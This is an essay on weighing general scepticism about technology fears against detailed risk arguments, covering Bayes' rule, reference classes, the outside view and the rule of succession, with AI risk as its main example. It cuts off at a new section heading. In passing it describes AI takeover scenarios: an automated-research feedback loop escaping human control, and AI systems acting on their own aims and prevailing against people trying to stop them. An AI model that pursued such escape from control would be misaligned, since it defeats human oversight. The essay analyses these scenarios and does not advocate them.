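# Priors and specific arguments: when general scepticism about technology fears should outweigh a detailed case for a particular risk

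## The question and the terms it needs

Disputes about the dangers of new technologies often follow one pattern. One person describes how a technology could do great harm. Another answers that people feared earlier technologies too, and that most of what they feared never happened. The first person objects that this answer does not address the harm described, and from there the two tend to repeat themselves. They disagree about how much a general record of past alarms should count as evidence against a particular argument for a new one. Statisticians, philosophers and psychologists who study forecasting have all worked on parts of the problem, and most current examples concern artificial intelligence (AI).

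### What the two sides are arguing about

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a current case for alarm. Its 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems that enlarge it further. If the loop runs fast enough, years of progress could fit into months, and people could lose control of the resulting systems.

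The paper also lists what might stop the loop. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more. To account for ideas getting harder to find, the paper uses a number, r, the "returns to research effort". Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. The estimates it cites, from historical data on three subfields of AI research, centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. This is a *specific argument*, meaning one based on facts about the technology itself, and a critic can attack it at any step.

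People usually reply instead by citing earlier fears about technology. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, a column for the Irish site TechCentral, mentions grey goo (imagined swarms of tiny machines that copy themselves without limit), "Frankenfoods" (genetically modified crops) and 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster". Kitson concludes that any new technology brings an overblown panic. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, likewise calls history "a helpful guide". This kind of reply, which has no bearing on the value of r, is *generic scepticism*: doubt about a warning based only on how warnings or technologies of its kind have usually turned out.

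Three questions are tangled together in the exchange.

- What should one predict from the record? This is a matter of counting: among warnings like this one, how many came true?
- Is the argument sound? For Chan and colleagues that means asking whether r really exceeds 1, whether experiments will run short of computing power, and so on.
- What do other people's reactions show? Most people who wave a warning away have not studied it, and some of those who believe it have not studied it either. Their opinions may still be evidence of something.

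In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, Marc Andreessen disputes fears about AI by appealing to history, challenging the argument and criticising the people who make it. He writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, but he concedes that many new technologies did lead to bad outcomes and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. He argues that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will, and he asks what observation could ever show the warning to be false. He also says that some of the people raising the alarm earn their living from it and that some belong to a cult.

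Any of these points could be right while the others are wrong. If AI systems cannot have goals, that would be reassuring even if every earlier panic had proved justified. Similarly, showing that a cult holds a belief does not show that the belief is false.

A dispute in autumn 2026 is a good example of people answering one question when they meant to answer another. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* replied that the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities, and complained that journalists had hardly asked where the claims came from. That complaint is a fair objection to anyone who believed the warning because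 insiders gave it, but it doesn't count against the two-part mechanism, since the loop would work or fail in the same way if nobody at Anthropic had ever mentioned it.

The questions do overlap in places. Chan and colleagues note that feedback loops are not new, since better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. They suggest that AI may differ in how much of the work on its own successors it could do. The specific argument therefore includes a comparison from the historical record and has to hold up against it.

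### Priors, evidence and Bayes' rule

Probability theory has a standard way to combine a record with an argument, using a few terms. A *prior probability*, or prior, is how likely someone judges a claim to be before considering a given piece of evidence or argument. The *posterior probability* is how likely they judge it afterwards. Priors often come from a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of some kind. Those past cases are the *reference class*.

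Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian collects 100 past warnings of technological disaster and finds that 1 came true. The 100 warnings are the reference class, and the 1 per cent that came true is the base rate. Someone who knows nothing else about a new warning of the same kind can reasonably start by giving it a 1 per cent chance of coming true. A list of false alarms alone, however long, can't provide a base rate, because calculating one also requires counting the warnings that proved right.

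Evidence then moves the starting figure. How far it moves depends on the *likelihood ratio*: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The University of Dundee's text on *Bayes' rule* gives the relation in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Or, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

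The probability that H and E both hold is P(H) × P(E | H), and the probability that E holds without H is P(not-H) × P(E | not-H). Dividing the first by the second gives the rule.

A prior of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, the posterior odds are 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9 per cent. Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose that of 2,000 warnings, 20 are true and 1,980 are false, and that half of the true ones and one in twenty of the false ones come with an argument in which competent critics can find no mistake. That makes 10 true warnings and 99 false ones with such an argument. Someone who knows only that a warning belongs to this group should think it has 10 chances in 109 of being true.

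Here are the posterior probabilities for a few other combinations.

| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 99 | Likelihood ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

Under Bayes' rule, a prior sets how much evidence a claim needs. Only a prior of exactly zero "overrides" an argument, as people sometimes say a low prior does. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 multiplies the odds by 99 whatever the prior. It makes a claim with a prior of 1 in 100 as likely as not, and raises one with a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 per cent. If evidence raises the probability of a harm from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, a sceptic who remains unconvinced is reasoning correctly, and so is someone who says the risk is now much higher and might be worth acting on if the harm were large enough.

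An argument also makes almost no difference if its likelihood ratio is close to 1, which happens when people would produce an equally good argument whether or not the danger was real. The ratio depends mostly on how often false warnings come with such an argument. If every true warning came with a persuasive argument, but 70 per cent of false warnings did too, the ratio would be only about 1.4. Sceptics often say both that "warnings like yours rarely come true", which is a claim about the prior, and that "clever people can make a case like yours for anything", which is a claim about the likelihood ratio. The two claims need separate support.

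Large ratios are common in ordinary life. The post *strong evidence is common* gives the example of a person who says "I can juggle". Most people cannot juggle, yet the statement is usually enough reason to believe the person, because people who cannot juggle seldom claim that they can. A bare warning about a technology is much weaker evidence if, as the sceptic believes, people have often given such warnings sincerely and been wrong.

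An argument is also an unusual kind of evidence, because it may contain no new observation. The likelihood ratio applies to an event involving the argument, such as someone coming up with it. If hostile experts spend a month on the argument and find no error, that is another such event, and it would normally be much stronger evidence.

### The outside view and the inside view

Psychologists drew a similar contrast from studying how people plan. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They take an *inside view*, predicting from the details of the case at hand, and their forecasts are too optimistic because they anchor on plans and scenarios. The *outside view* is prediction from the record of similar cases. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside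 view* gives the example of a team estimating how long it will take to design an academic curriculum. The team can study the curriculum and its own members, or look up how long other teams took.

Planners use the outside view mostly to correct excessive optimism. Their evidence, which comes from late and over-budget projects, does not automatically justify using it to correct excessive fear, as critics of technology warnings do.

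Daniel Kahneman treats the outside view as a starting point to be adjusted with knowledge of the case. In the *McKinsey Quarterly* he describes someone guessing the height of a woman about whom they know only the city she lives in. The sensible guess is the average for women there. If the guesser then learns that her son is the starting centre of his high school basketball team, they should raise the estimate. Bayes' rule likewise starts with the base rate and then takes account of the particulars. Kahneman says the outside view gives a roughly correct estimate "if the reference class is properly chosen". He does not count his own most famous success with the method, a strikingly accurate forecast about a team he belonged to, as evidence for it, and calls the accuracy a fluke.

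With a new technology, people often disagree about whether that condition holds. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, groups AI with electricity and the internet. It contrasts this position with visions of AI, both hopeful and fearful, that treat it as something like a separate species. People who accept the grouping will look up how societies absorbed electricity, a record that people who reject it will consider irrelevant. Deciding whether the grouping is right requires asking what AI is and how it works, which are inside-view questions.

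A further difficulty is that "outside view" no longer has one meaning. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complained that the phrase was doing more harm than good. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, had earlier reviewed the research on superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and had come away recommending far more use of the outside view. Two years later he had heard people, himself included, apply the name to all of the following:

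- reference-class forecasting, meaning a probability worked out from how often similar events happened in similar situations;
- analogy, which he describes as a reference class with lower standards, since the cases can be few and the likeness loose;
- trend extrapolation;
- deference to the many, for example to expert surveys, markets or conventional wisdom;
- distrust of weird claims ("it sounds like science fiction");
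- correction for a suspected bias, by an amount that the person picks by feel;
- an intuitive average of several methods;
- a low prior of any origin, including a hunch.

A well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared both on this list and on his companion list of things people call the inside view.

Kokotajlo thought each of the methods had its place. He worried that people give undue credit to a hunch that something sounds silly because it shares a name with forecasts from reference classes, which have done well in researchers' tests. He guessed from conversations, without offering a count, that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He recommended that people drop both terms and say which method they mean.

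Several readers disagreed. A later reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a word, given how often people misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and that the distinction is real and wider than reference-class forecasting. Another had liked the post but kept using the terms anyway. For him, outside-view reasoning looks at patterns and inside-view reasoning looks at mechanisms. Keeping track of which is which helps him see what an argument is meant to do, though he said the label does not make either kind better. Kokotajlo granted that a milder rule, under which people ask each other what they mean, was very sensible, but he stood by the stronger one. He doubted that whatever the items on the list have in common affects how far to trust them.

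The two positions are easier to combine than the exchange suggests. The broad distinction between pattern and mechanism is useful because it fairly describes how Kitson's argument differs from that of Chan and colleagues, but it only sorts arguments into types. The forecasting research supports a pattern argument to the extent that someone has defined a class and counted the cases in it, and a handful of remembered scares falls well short of that.

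Generic scepticism here means the senses on Kokotajlo's list that rest on a record of warnings or technologies. These include reference-class forecasting and the looser analogy between a new alarm and old ones, which most newspaper columns use. The term excludes deference, which draws on what other people think and so belongs with the question about reactions. It also excludes distrust of weird claims, unless somebody has checked how often such claims turn out false. Extrapolating a trend in AI performance is excluded too, and can support alarm as easily as calm.

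Specific arguments need not be alarming. When Andreessen writes that AI has no goals because it is not alive, he is reasoning from the nature of the technology, and his claim needs to be checked just as the value of r does.

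## Base rates: when they predict well and which cases to count

### Where base rates have done well

The best-known evidence for starting from the record comes from a textbook project. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down privately how long the full draft would take. Estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 per cent had eventually given up, and that he could think of none among the rest that took less than seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team took eight years, and the ministry never used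 the book. Hayward (2013), in *Major projects*, reprints the exchange from the 1993 paper next to news of a costly computer system that Britain's health service had abandoned.

Fox already knew how other teams had fared when he wrote down his own guess, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. According to Kahneman, he had never connected that knowledge with the forecast for his own team. The record was Fox's recollection of an unstated number of teams, which Kahneman admits falls short of scientific standards. It was still useful because the gap between two years and seven is large enough to show up even in a rough record.

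Kahneman blames the delay on things nobody could have put in a plan, such as divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Each was unlikely, but many were possible. Other teams had also suffered unforeseen setbacks, so their completion times already included the usual amount of bad luck. *Forecasting with the Inside and Outside View*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about being late for work. Estimating the separate chances of oversleeping, missing the bus and losing one's keys would be hard, but anyone can count how many mornings they were late last month.

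Controlled studies of small tasks show the same pattern. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes one in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Japanese students who expected to hand in essays ten days early handed them in one day early, which was also when they told researchers they usually finished such work. They would have forecast better by relying on when they usually finished instead of on their plans.

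Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has collected the biggest records. In a 2002 paper, he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects and found that almost nine in ten cost more than planned. Rail projects overran by 45 per cent on average, bridges and tunnels by 34 per cent and roads by 20 per cent, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Demand forecasts were no better. When a potential investor asked for a check on the passenger numbers promised for a railway called the A-Train, Flyvbjerg looked at 475 transport ventures, including 62 comparable rail projects. Forecasters had significantly overestimated demand in 53 of the 62, according to strategy+business' *Looking Outside*.

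Researchers disagree about why the forecasts are so bad. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, blames the inside view, as Kahneman and Lovallo did. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors suspected that promoters of transport projects often understate costs deliberately to win approval. A base rate corrects for both honest optimism and lying, so an investor can use it without knowing which one distorted a forecast. Similarly, if some past alarmists were mistaken and others wanted attention, a record of warnings would include both kinds of false alarm.

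The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether the lesson extends to politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he gathered tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. Crude statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat most of the experts. In later tournaments, which a US intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015, his team randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module of under an hour that taught them, among other things, to look for comparison classes. Their accuracy scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than those of untrained forecasters. Because the module covered several techniques, the improvement can't be credited to base rates alone. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner advise starting with the outside view and then adjusting. For example, a forecaster judging whether a particular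 family owns a pet would start with the share of American households that own one, about 62 per cent, and then consider details about the family.

Most of the tournament questions were about familiar kinds of event, such as whether a leader would lose office or a ceasefire would hold, and were resolved within about a year. In the earlier study, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance on forecasts about five years ahead. Tetlock's results are therefore good evidence for starting with a base rate when there are many similar past cases, but much weaker evidence about an unbuilt technology whose effects may take decades to appear.

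In a passage that Robin Hanson (2007) quotes in *Beware the Inside View*, Kahneman and Lovallo call the outside view a conservative approach that "will fail to predict extreme and exceptional events" but does well with common ones. This limit matters for disasters, because a method that is right about 99 ordinary technologies and wrong about one catastrophic one would be 99% accurate but would miss the only case anyone was worried about. In the same passage, they warn against treating an outcome as impossible because no plausible scenario for it comes to mind, a mistake sceptics can make as easily as planners.

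### When a record carries over to a new case

The successes described so far depend on the same kind of process producing the new case and the old ones. Fox's teams all had to write a textbook from scratch and satisfy committees, while their members had other things going on in their lives. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing balls from a barrel. If the earlier balls were drawn blindly from the same barrel, they are good evidence about the next one. Applied to a record of real cases, this means that the new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other, and similar forces should be at work in it. Whoever compiled the record should also have chosen all the cases by the same criterion.

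Cases that look alike on the surface don't necessarily belong in the same reference class. Someone who has finished their Christmas shopping one day early every year has an excellent record of meeting a deadline, but it would be silly to conclude that they will finish a textbook one day early. Yudkowsky (2008) uses this example in *The Outside View's Domain* to show that even enthusiasts for the outside view rely on common sense about which tasks work alike.

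People who are sceptical of technology fears often assume that new technologies go wrong at first, but that people notice the damage and fix the cause, so things turn out well in the end. This happened with the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin, and aircraft makers changed how they designed and tested cabins. For this process to work, people who can investigate the first failure have to survive it, they have to find the cause in time, and somebody has to be able to change or withdraw the technology.

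Suppose a historian examines 100 technologies (the numbers are invented). Forty had a serious early failure that people then corrected, the other 60 had none, and no technology ended in lasting disaster, so the base rate for lasting disaster is 0 in 100. Now someone argues that a new technology is different because nobody could correct its first serious failure. This person can accept the historian's data and still object that the zero describes technologies whose failures people could correct. If the argument is right, the relevant base rate is closer to 40 in 100, the share that had a serious early failure. Rechecking the historian's count would not answer this objection, which is about whether the count applies to the new technology.

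Forty per cent would probably be too high, though, because most early failures are small. The Comet crashes killed everyone on board, but the rest of the world could study the wreckage. Anyone making this argument has to show that the first failure would be both large and uncorrectable, and that no smaller failures would come earlier and give people time to act. They also need evidence that the technology can't be corrected. Chan and colleagues' feedback loop provides some if it works as they describe, because correction takes time, and there would be little of it if years of progress happened in months. If the loop is slower, the old record becomes more relevant again.

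A sceptic can also count how often people have predicted that a technology's first failure would be irrecoverable, and how often they were right. This would be a fair use of the record because it covers the kind of claim now in dispute. Someone would have to find and check those predictions, rather than just list technologies that turned out well.

### How far the outside view extends

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, have argued for years about whether the outside view works beyond familiar tasks. In an early exchange, on a futurist mailing list in 2005, one proposed reference class was cases where someone predicted an event and said that nothing earlier resembled it. Yudkowsky objected in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that people who invent a class after forming an opinion tend to remember the examples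 that suit it. He asked why the class shouldn't instead be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. For him, taking an outside view meant looking up "what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing".

Hanson argues for using the outside view widely because the inside view can feel convincing even when it is wrong. In *Beware the Inside View* he describes doing a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle from a box that a relative had already opened. Several times he was sure he had ruled out every possible place for a piece, and he was tempted to conclude that many pieces were missing or that some belonged to another puzzle. He reminded himself that so many faults were unlikely, and in the end one piece was missing and none were extra. When he was learning to program, he suspected the computer whenever he couldn't find an error in his code,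 but the error was nearly always his. He thinks most, perhaps all, ways of overcoming bias consist of letting an outside view overrule an inside one.

Kahneman and Lovallo report a result that gives him some support. When people say they are 99 per cent sure of individual answers, they are right only about 80 per cent of the time. When researchers ask the same people afterwards how many questions they got right overall, the overconfidence disappears. People evidently judge a batch of their answers better than they judge each answer by itself.

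Hanson applied the outside view to the whole of economic history. His *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, treats the past as a series of abrupt jumps to faster growth. By his figures, as Yudkowsky quotes them, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the human population doubled every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 years under farming, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated to a next stage in which the economy would double every week or two. That forecast is hardly reassuring, but he took the way farming and industry had spread as a reason to doubt that one small AI project would take over the world.

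Yudkowsky replies in *The Outside View's Domain* with a dialogue in which Plato argues that souls survive death. Plato reasons that life must follow death because waking follows sleeping. He says that anyone who points out differences between sleep and death is making the same excuses as a software manager who insists that his project will finish on time. His opponent, Phaecrinon, answers that engineers design things unlike anything anyone has built. Very few arrangements of metal and fuel will land on the Moon, and engineers had to know in advance that theirs was one of them. Plato says we trust engineers because they have a record of such successes. Phaecrinon replies that Plato has now conceded that the rule against inside views has exceptions, and that the remaining question is which cases are exceptions.

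Phaecrinon argues that detailed calculation predicts better than the statistics of past cases when people understand all the parts precisely, as with a bridge. The record predicts better when many people have done the same task and usually expect it to go better than it does. Both methods may fail when a process is new and poorly understood. He recommends reasoning about what is known of the internal causes, with much more uncertainty than one would have about Christmas shopping, and drawing even a tentative conclusion only when the considerations are extremely lopsided.

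In *Are Meta Views Outside Views?* (Hanson, 2008), Hanson answered this kind of restriction by suggesting that the simplest policy is to do one's best with each view and combine the results. Anyone who wants to drop the outside view for some topic needs a reason to think the inside view does better there. He argued that this reason will most likely come from comparing how the two views have done in similar situations, which is itself an outside view. He also said he was not sure that people know much about which topics favour which view.

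That seems right, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because comparing methods requires a reference class of past forecasts, which raises the disagreement about classes again. The comparison should include planners' failures with textbooks and railways as well as engineers' successes with rockets. The most useful cases would be old forecasts about unprecedented technologies, sorted by whether the forecaster reasoned from causes or from precedent and then checked against what happened, but neither man offered such a comparison. Yudkowsky's condition is a fair description of where the evidence for base rates comes from, but there is no comparable evidence for reasoning loosely about the causes of something new.

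The 2010 exchange narrowed the disagreement somewhat. Yudkowsky complained that people were using "Outside View!" to stop discussion, as if the homework studies had shown that nobody should think about how a self-improving AI would work. Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the conversation. He described inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, distinguished by how closely their concepts stay to visible features of known value. He wanted both sides to examine the track records of concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky did not object to that, but he still thought that in cases like these people choose a reference class to fit a conclusion they have already reached, and that naming the class then hides how they reached it.

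Both of them would let someone who has examined a record use it to distrust a detailed argument. They differ over how much that distrust should weigh when the argument concerns something unlike the cases in the record. Plato ends Yudkowsky's dialogue by pointing out that an argument about causes may be easier to conduct without being more accurate. For example, two people could agree on a mechanism and both be wrong.

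### The reference class problem

Even someone who accepts Hanson's position has to decide which cases to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it's much older than the debate about AI. John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that nine out of ten English people who live in Madeira are worse off for it, but nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from living there. John Smith, who is English and has consumption, is deciding whether to go. Both statistics can be true, and both describe groups he belongs to. He also belongs to indefinitely many other groups, so the statistics don't determine a single probability that he would benefit.

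Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that means finding records of English people with consumption who moved to Madeira. Reichenbach thought that if there are none, no formal rule could decide the question, and one could only gather more information about people in both groups.

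Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem doesn't affect only people who define probability as a frequency. He finds that each of the main rival accounts, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, either faces a version of the problem or says too little about which probabilities a person should have. He thinks part of the problem goes away once people accept that a probability is always relative to something. Smith has one chance of benefiting from a boat trip given that he is English and another given that he has consumption, and there is no further fact about "his" chance. Hájek concedes that the practical part of the problem remains, because Smith still has to decide whether to take the trip.

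New technologies are much harder to assign to a reference class than John Smith. Yudkowsky collected three classes that people had used for self-improving AI. One commenter grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or bad, which the commenter said had never come true. Hanson grouped it with jumps in economic growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play "reference class tennis", as he calls it, he would choose the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look foolish. He pointed out that whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class.

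The table below places the same AI system in four reference classes. The priors are invented, and "disaster" means lasting harm to most of humanity. The last column gives the probability of disaster after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Reference class | Reason for including AI | Invented prior for disaster | After evidence with ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | Companies sell it to the public and fix faults after complaints | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
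| Powerful weapons | States want it for military advantage, and it could do harm on a large scale | 1 in 10 | 53% |
| Prophecies of doom | People say that it will end the world | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| Arrivals of a more capable species | It may come to outdo humans at most of what gives them control | 1 in 2 | 91% |

All of the reasons are true and reasonable. People buy AI as a product, and armies want it. The comparison with species is the loosest, but it is based on real cases. Most of the large animals of Australia and the Americas died out after humans arrived, though researchers still argue about how much the climate contributed. Two people can treat the new evidence identically and still finish at 0.1 per cent and 91 per cent if one reads only the first row and the other reads only the last. Most of their disagreement comes from the class each chose.

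The prophecy class consists of things people said, whereas the other three consist of things that people made or that appeared. Someone who starts from a record of technologies can treat the existence of a serious warning as new evidence, but someone who starts from a record of warnings has already used that fact and shouldn't count it twice. Finding the base rate for prophecies requires counting how many past alarms were false.

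### Ways of choosing

Reichenbach's rule works well for insurers, who have millions of customers and can narrow a class by age, occupation and health while keeping plenty of people in it. With a new technology, narrowing the class uses up the cases almost at once. There are many inventions, fewer that could cause mass deaths, and perhaps none that could also do the research needed to improve themselves. Narrowing also lets people choose the answer they want. Yudkowsky's Plato worries about the manager who decides that his project belongs with projects that finished on time, and a person warning of a danger could likewise keep adding criteria to the class until only the frightening precedents remained.

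Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that making many predictions at once helps with the reference class problem, which statistical tools can then reduce efficiently. For example, a hospital that predicts outcomes for thousands of patients can check whether its predictions hold up among smokers, among the over-seventies and among people who are both. But Roth and Tolbert say that these tools can't solve the problem for an individual case, and a warning about one unprecedented technology is an individual case.

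Another remedy is to use several classes together. Kahneman, deferring to Flyvbjerg as the expert, has suggested checking more than one. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster has more thinking to do. For a film, one might look at the director's earlier films and at other films of the same genre. This is good advice partly because it shows when a base rate depends heavily on the class chosen, which a person who sees only the consumer-product row of the table can't tell.

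When the classes disagree, their average depends heavily on which kind of average is used. The ordinary mean of the four invented priors is about 15 per cent, nearly all of it from the species row. Multiplying the four odds together and taking the fourth root, another common method, gives just under 2 per cent. Adding a fifth class, such as kitchen appliances, would lower either figure without adding any information about AI. An average is easier to defend when there is a reason to weight the classes equally, and there isn't one here.

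The remaining remedy is to weight each class by how closely its causes match those of the new case. The consumer-product record should count for more if the things that kept those products safe, such as complaints, lawsuits and recalls, would also restrain a powerful AI system. The species record should count for more if AI systems could come to act on aims of their own and prevail against people who tried to stop them. The same technology can also belong to different classes for different questions. One commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue thought the outside view worked for estimating how much progress a small team would make towards powerful AI, but much less well for estimating how powerful AI can be. Research teams have a long record to estimate from, but no earlier machine shows how powerful AI can be.

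This is the best of the remedies because it applies the condition under which base rates predict well. But like grouping AI with electricity, it requires looking at how the technology works. A general sceptic who classes AI as a consumer product has to answer the objection that companies could not recall it. Two people may still give the classes different weights, but they would at least be disagreeing about something that evidence could help settle, such as whether operators can reliably shut a system down.

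### A record with no disasters

Suppose we have chosen a reference class of 100 technologies, and all of them were harmless. The observed frequency of disaster is zero, but if we took zero as the prior, no later evidence could raise it. A prior of zero is also a much stronger claim than 100 cases can support. If 3 per cent of all technologies ended in disaster, a sample of 100 would still contain no disasters about one time in twenty.

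Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, worked out a less drastic answer, now known as the rule of succession. If an outcome has occurred s times in n cases, the probability that it occurs in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no disasters in 100 technologies this gives 1/102, or about 1 per cent. To derive it, suppose that every technology has the same chance p of disaster. Nobody knows p, and before seeing any cases every value between 0 and 1 is equally probable. The chance of seeing n harmless technologies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long harmless run makes small values of p more credible than large ones. Averaging p over all its possible values, weighted by how well each explains the run, gives

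P(disaster next | none in n) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The top one equals 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] and the bottom one 1/(n + 1).

The assumption that all values of p are equally probable at the start is strong. With no cases at all, the rule gives a one in two chance that the first technology will be a disaster, which few people would accept. Someone who began by expecting about 1 disaster in 100, and held that view as firmly as if they had already seen about 100 cases, would lower their estimate to roughly 1 in 200 after the same harmless run. The rule is most useful for giving a rough estimate when there is little other evidence.

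The estimate also depends on how the cases are counted. If a historian lists each model of aircraft, drug and pesticide separately and reaches 1,000 harmless technologies, the rule gives about 0.1 per cent. If the historian groups the same technologies into 20 broad families, it gives about 4.5 per cent. The rule also treats the cases as independent once p is fixed, but 50 similar pesticides may be safe for one shared reason and so provide much less information than 50 unrelated inventions. It also assumes that any harm from the listed technologies would already have appeared, but one that came into use five years ago may not have had time to cause harm.

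A 1 per cent chance of disaster per technology adds up over a series. Under the same assumptions, after a record of 100 harmless technologies, the probability that the next 100 will also all be harmless is 101/201, so the chance of at least one disaster among them is about one half.

Most of all, the rule assumes that the next technology has the same p as the rest, which is the condition about shared processes again. Laplace recognised this difficulty in his famous sunrise example. He calculated that after 5,000 years of recorded sunrises, the odds of another one tomorrow were 1,826,214 to 1, but added that the odds would be far greater for anyone who understood what makes the sun come up.

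## What the record of past technology fears can show

The rule of succession turns a count into a probability, but people who answer a warning by listing old scares have seldom counted anything. Spelled out, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have often feared new technologies.
2. Most of those fears proved false.
3. The present fear is of the same kind.
4. So the present fear is probably false.

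A base rate is a sensible place to start, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A fear with a one in five chance of being right is "probably false", yet most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a one in five chance of crashing. The larger problems are in the premises, and in a short version of the argument that omits the second premise.

### The coffee comparison

The short version of the argument cites a single past scare. According to the blogger algon33 in *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. In a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander parodied the comparison by imagining someone who wrongly thought that halibut were not fish, and concluding that AI must therefore be a fish.

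Alexander considered what better argument people might be making. They might mean that most technologies don't go wrong, but they make the same reply about overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. They might mean that the world never ends, but those two fears were about many people dying, and he thinks plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true, such as those about the Second World War and AIDS. A reader replied that a sceptic he knew would say nobody had predicted these far enough ahead. Alexander also noticed that this form of argument works just as well in reverse. Someone could use an anecdote he had once liked, about the physicist Ernest Rutherford wrongly dismissing atomic energy, to "prove" that any dismissed technology will arrive.

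A single case is weak evidence mainly because somebody chose it. Alexander gives the example of someone who argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If that person was looking for points in Russia's favour, we learn only that Russia is ahead on at least one of a hundred things that matter, which anyone would have expected. The tanks would be slightly stronger evidence if the person had picked one of the hundred at random.

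Suppose we want to know whether 90 per cent of past technology fears were false or only 50 per cent. A fear picked at random would turn out false with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Nine fears picked at random would all be false with probability 0.9⁹ or 0.5⁹, a ratio of about 200. But someone who looks for nine false fears will find them in either case, so a hand-picked list has a ratio of about 1, however long it is.

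Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* (2026) lists nine past technology fears: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet with social media. All but the bicycle are ways of recording, communicating or entertaining. The list includes no drugs, chemicals or building materials.

Alexander says that anyone who uses past panics as a rule of thumb for doubting new fears must first show that panics outnumber the cases where people ignored a real danger. His examples of ignored dangers include tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. He admits that perhaps nobody has met this standard and that it would rule out most ordinary argument.

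Someone who has just heard a warning wants to know what share of warnings come true. That calculation should count ignored warnings that came true but exclude disasters that nobody warned about. Unforeseen disasters are a reason to worry more in general, but they are little evidence about whether a particular warning is right.

### How often people have feared new technologies

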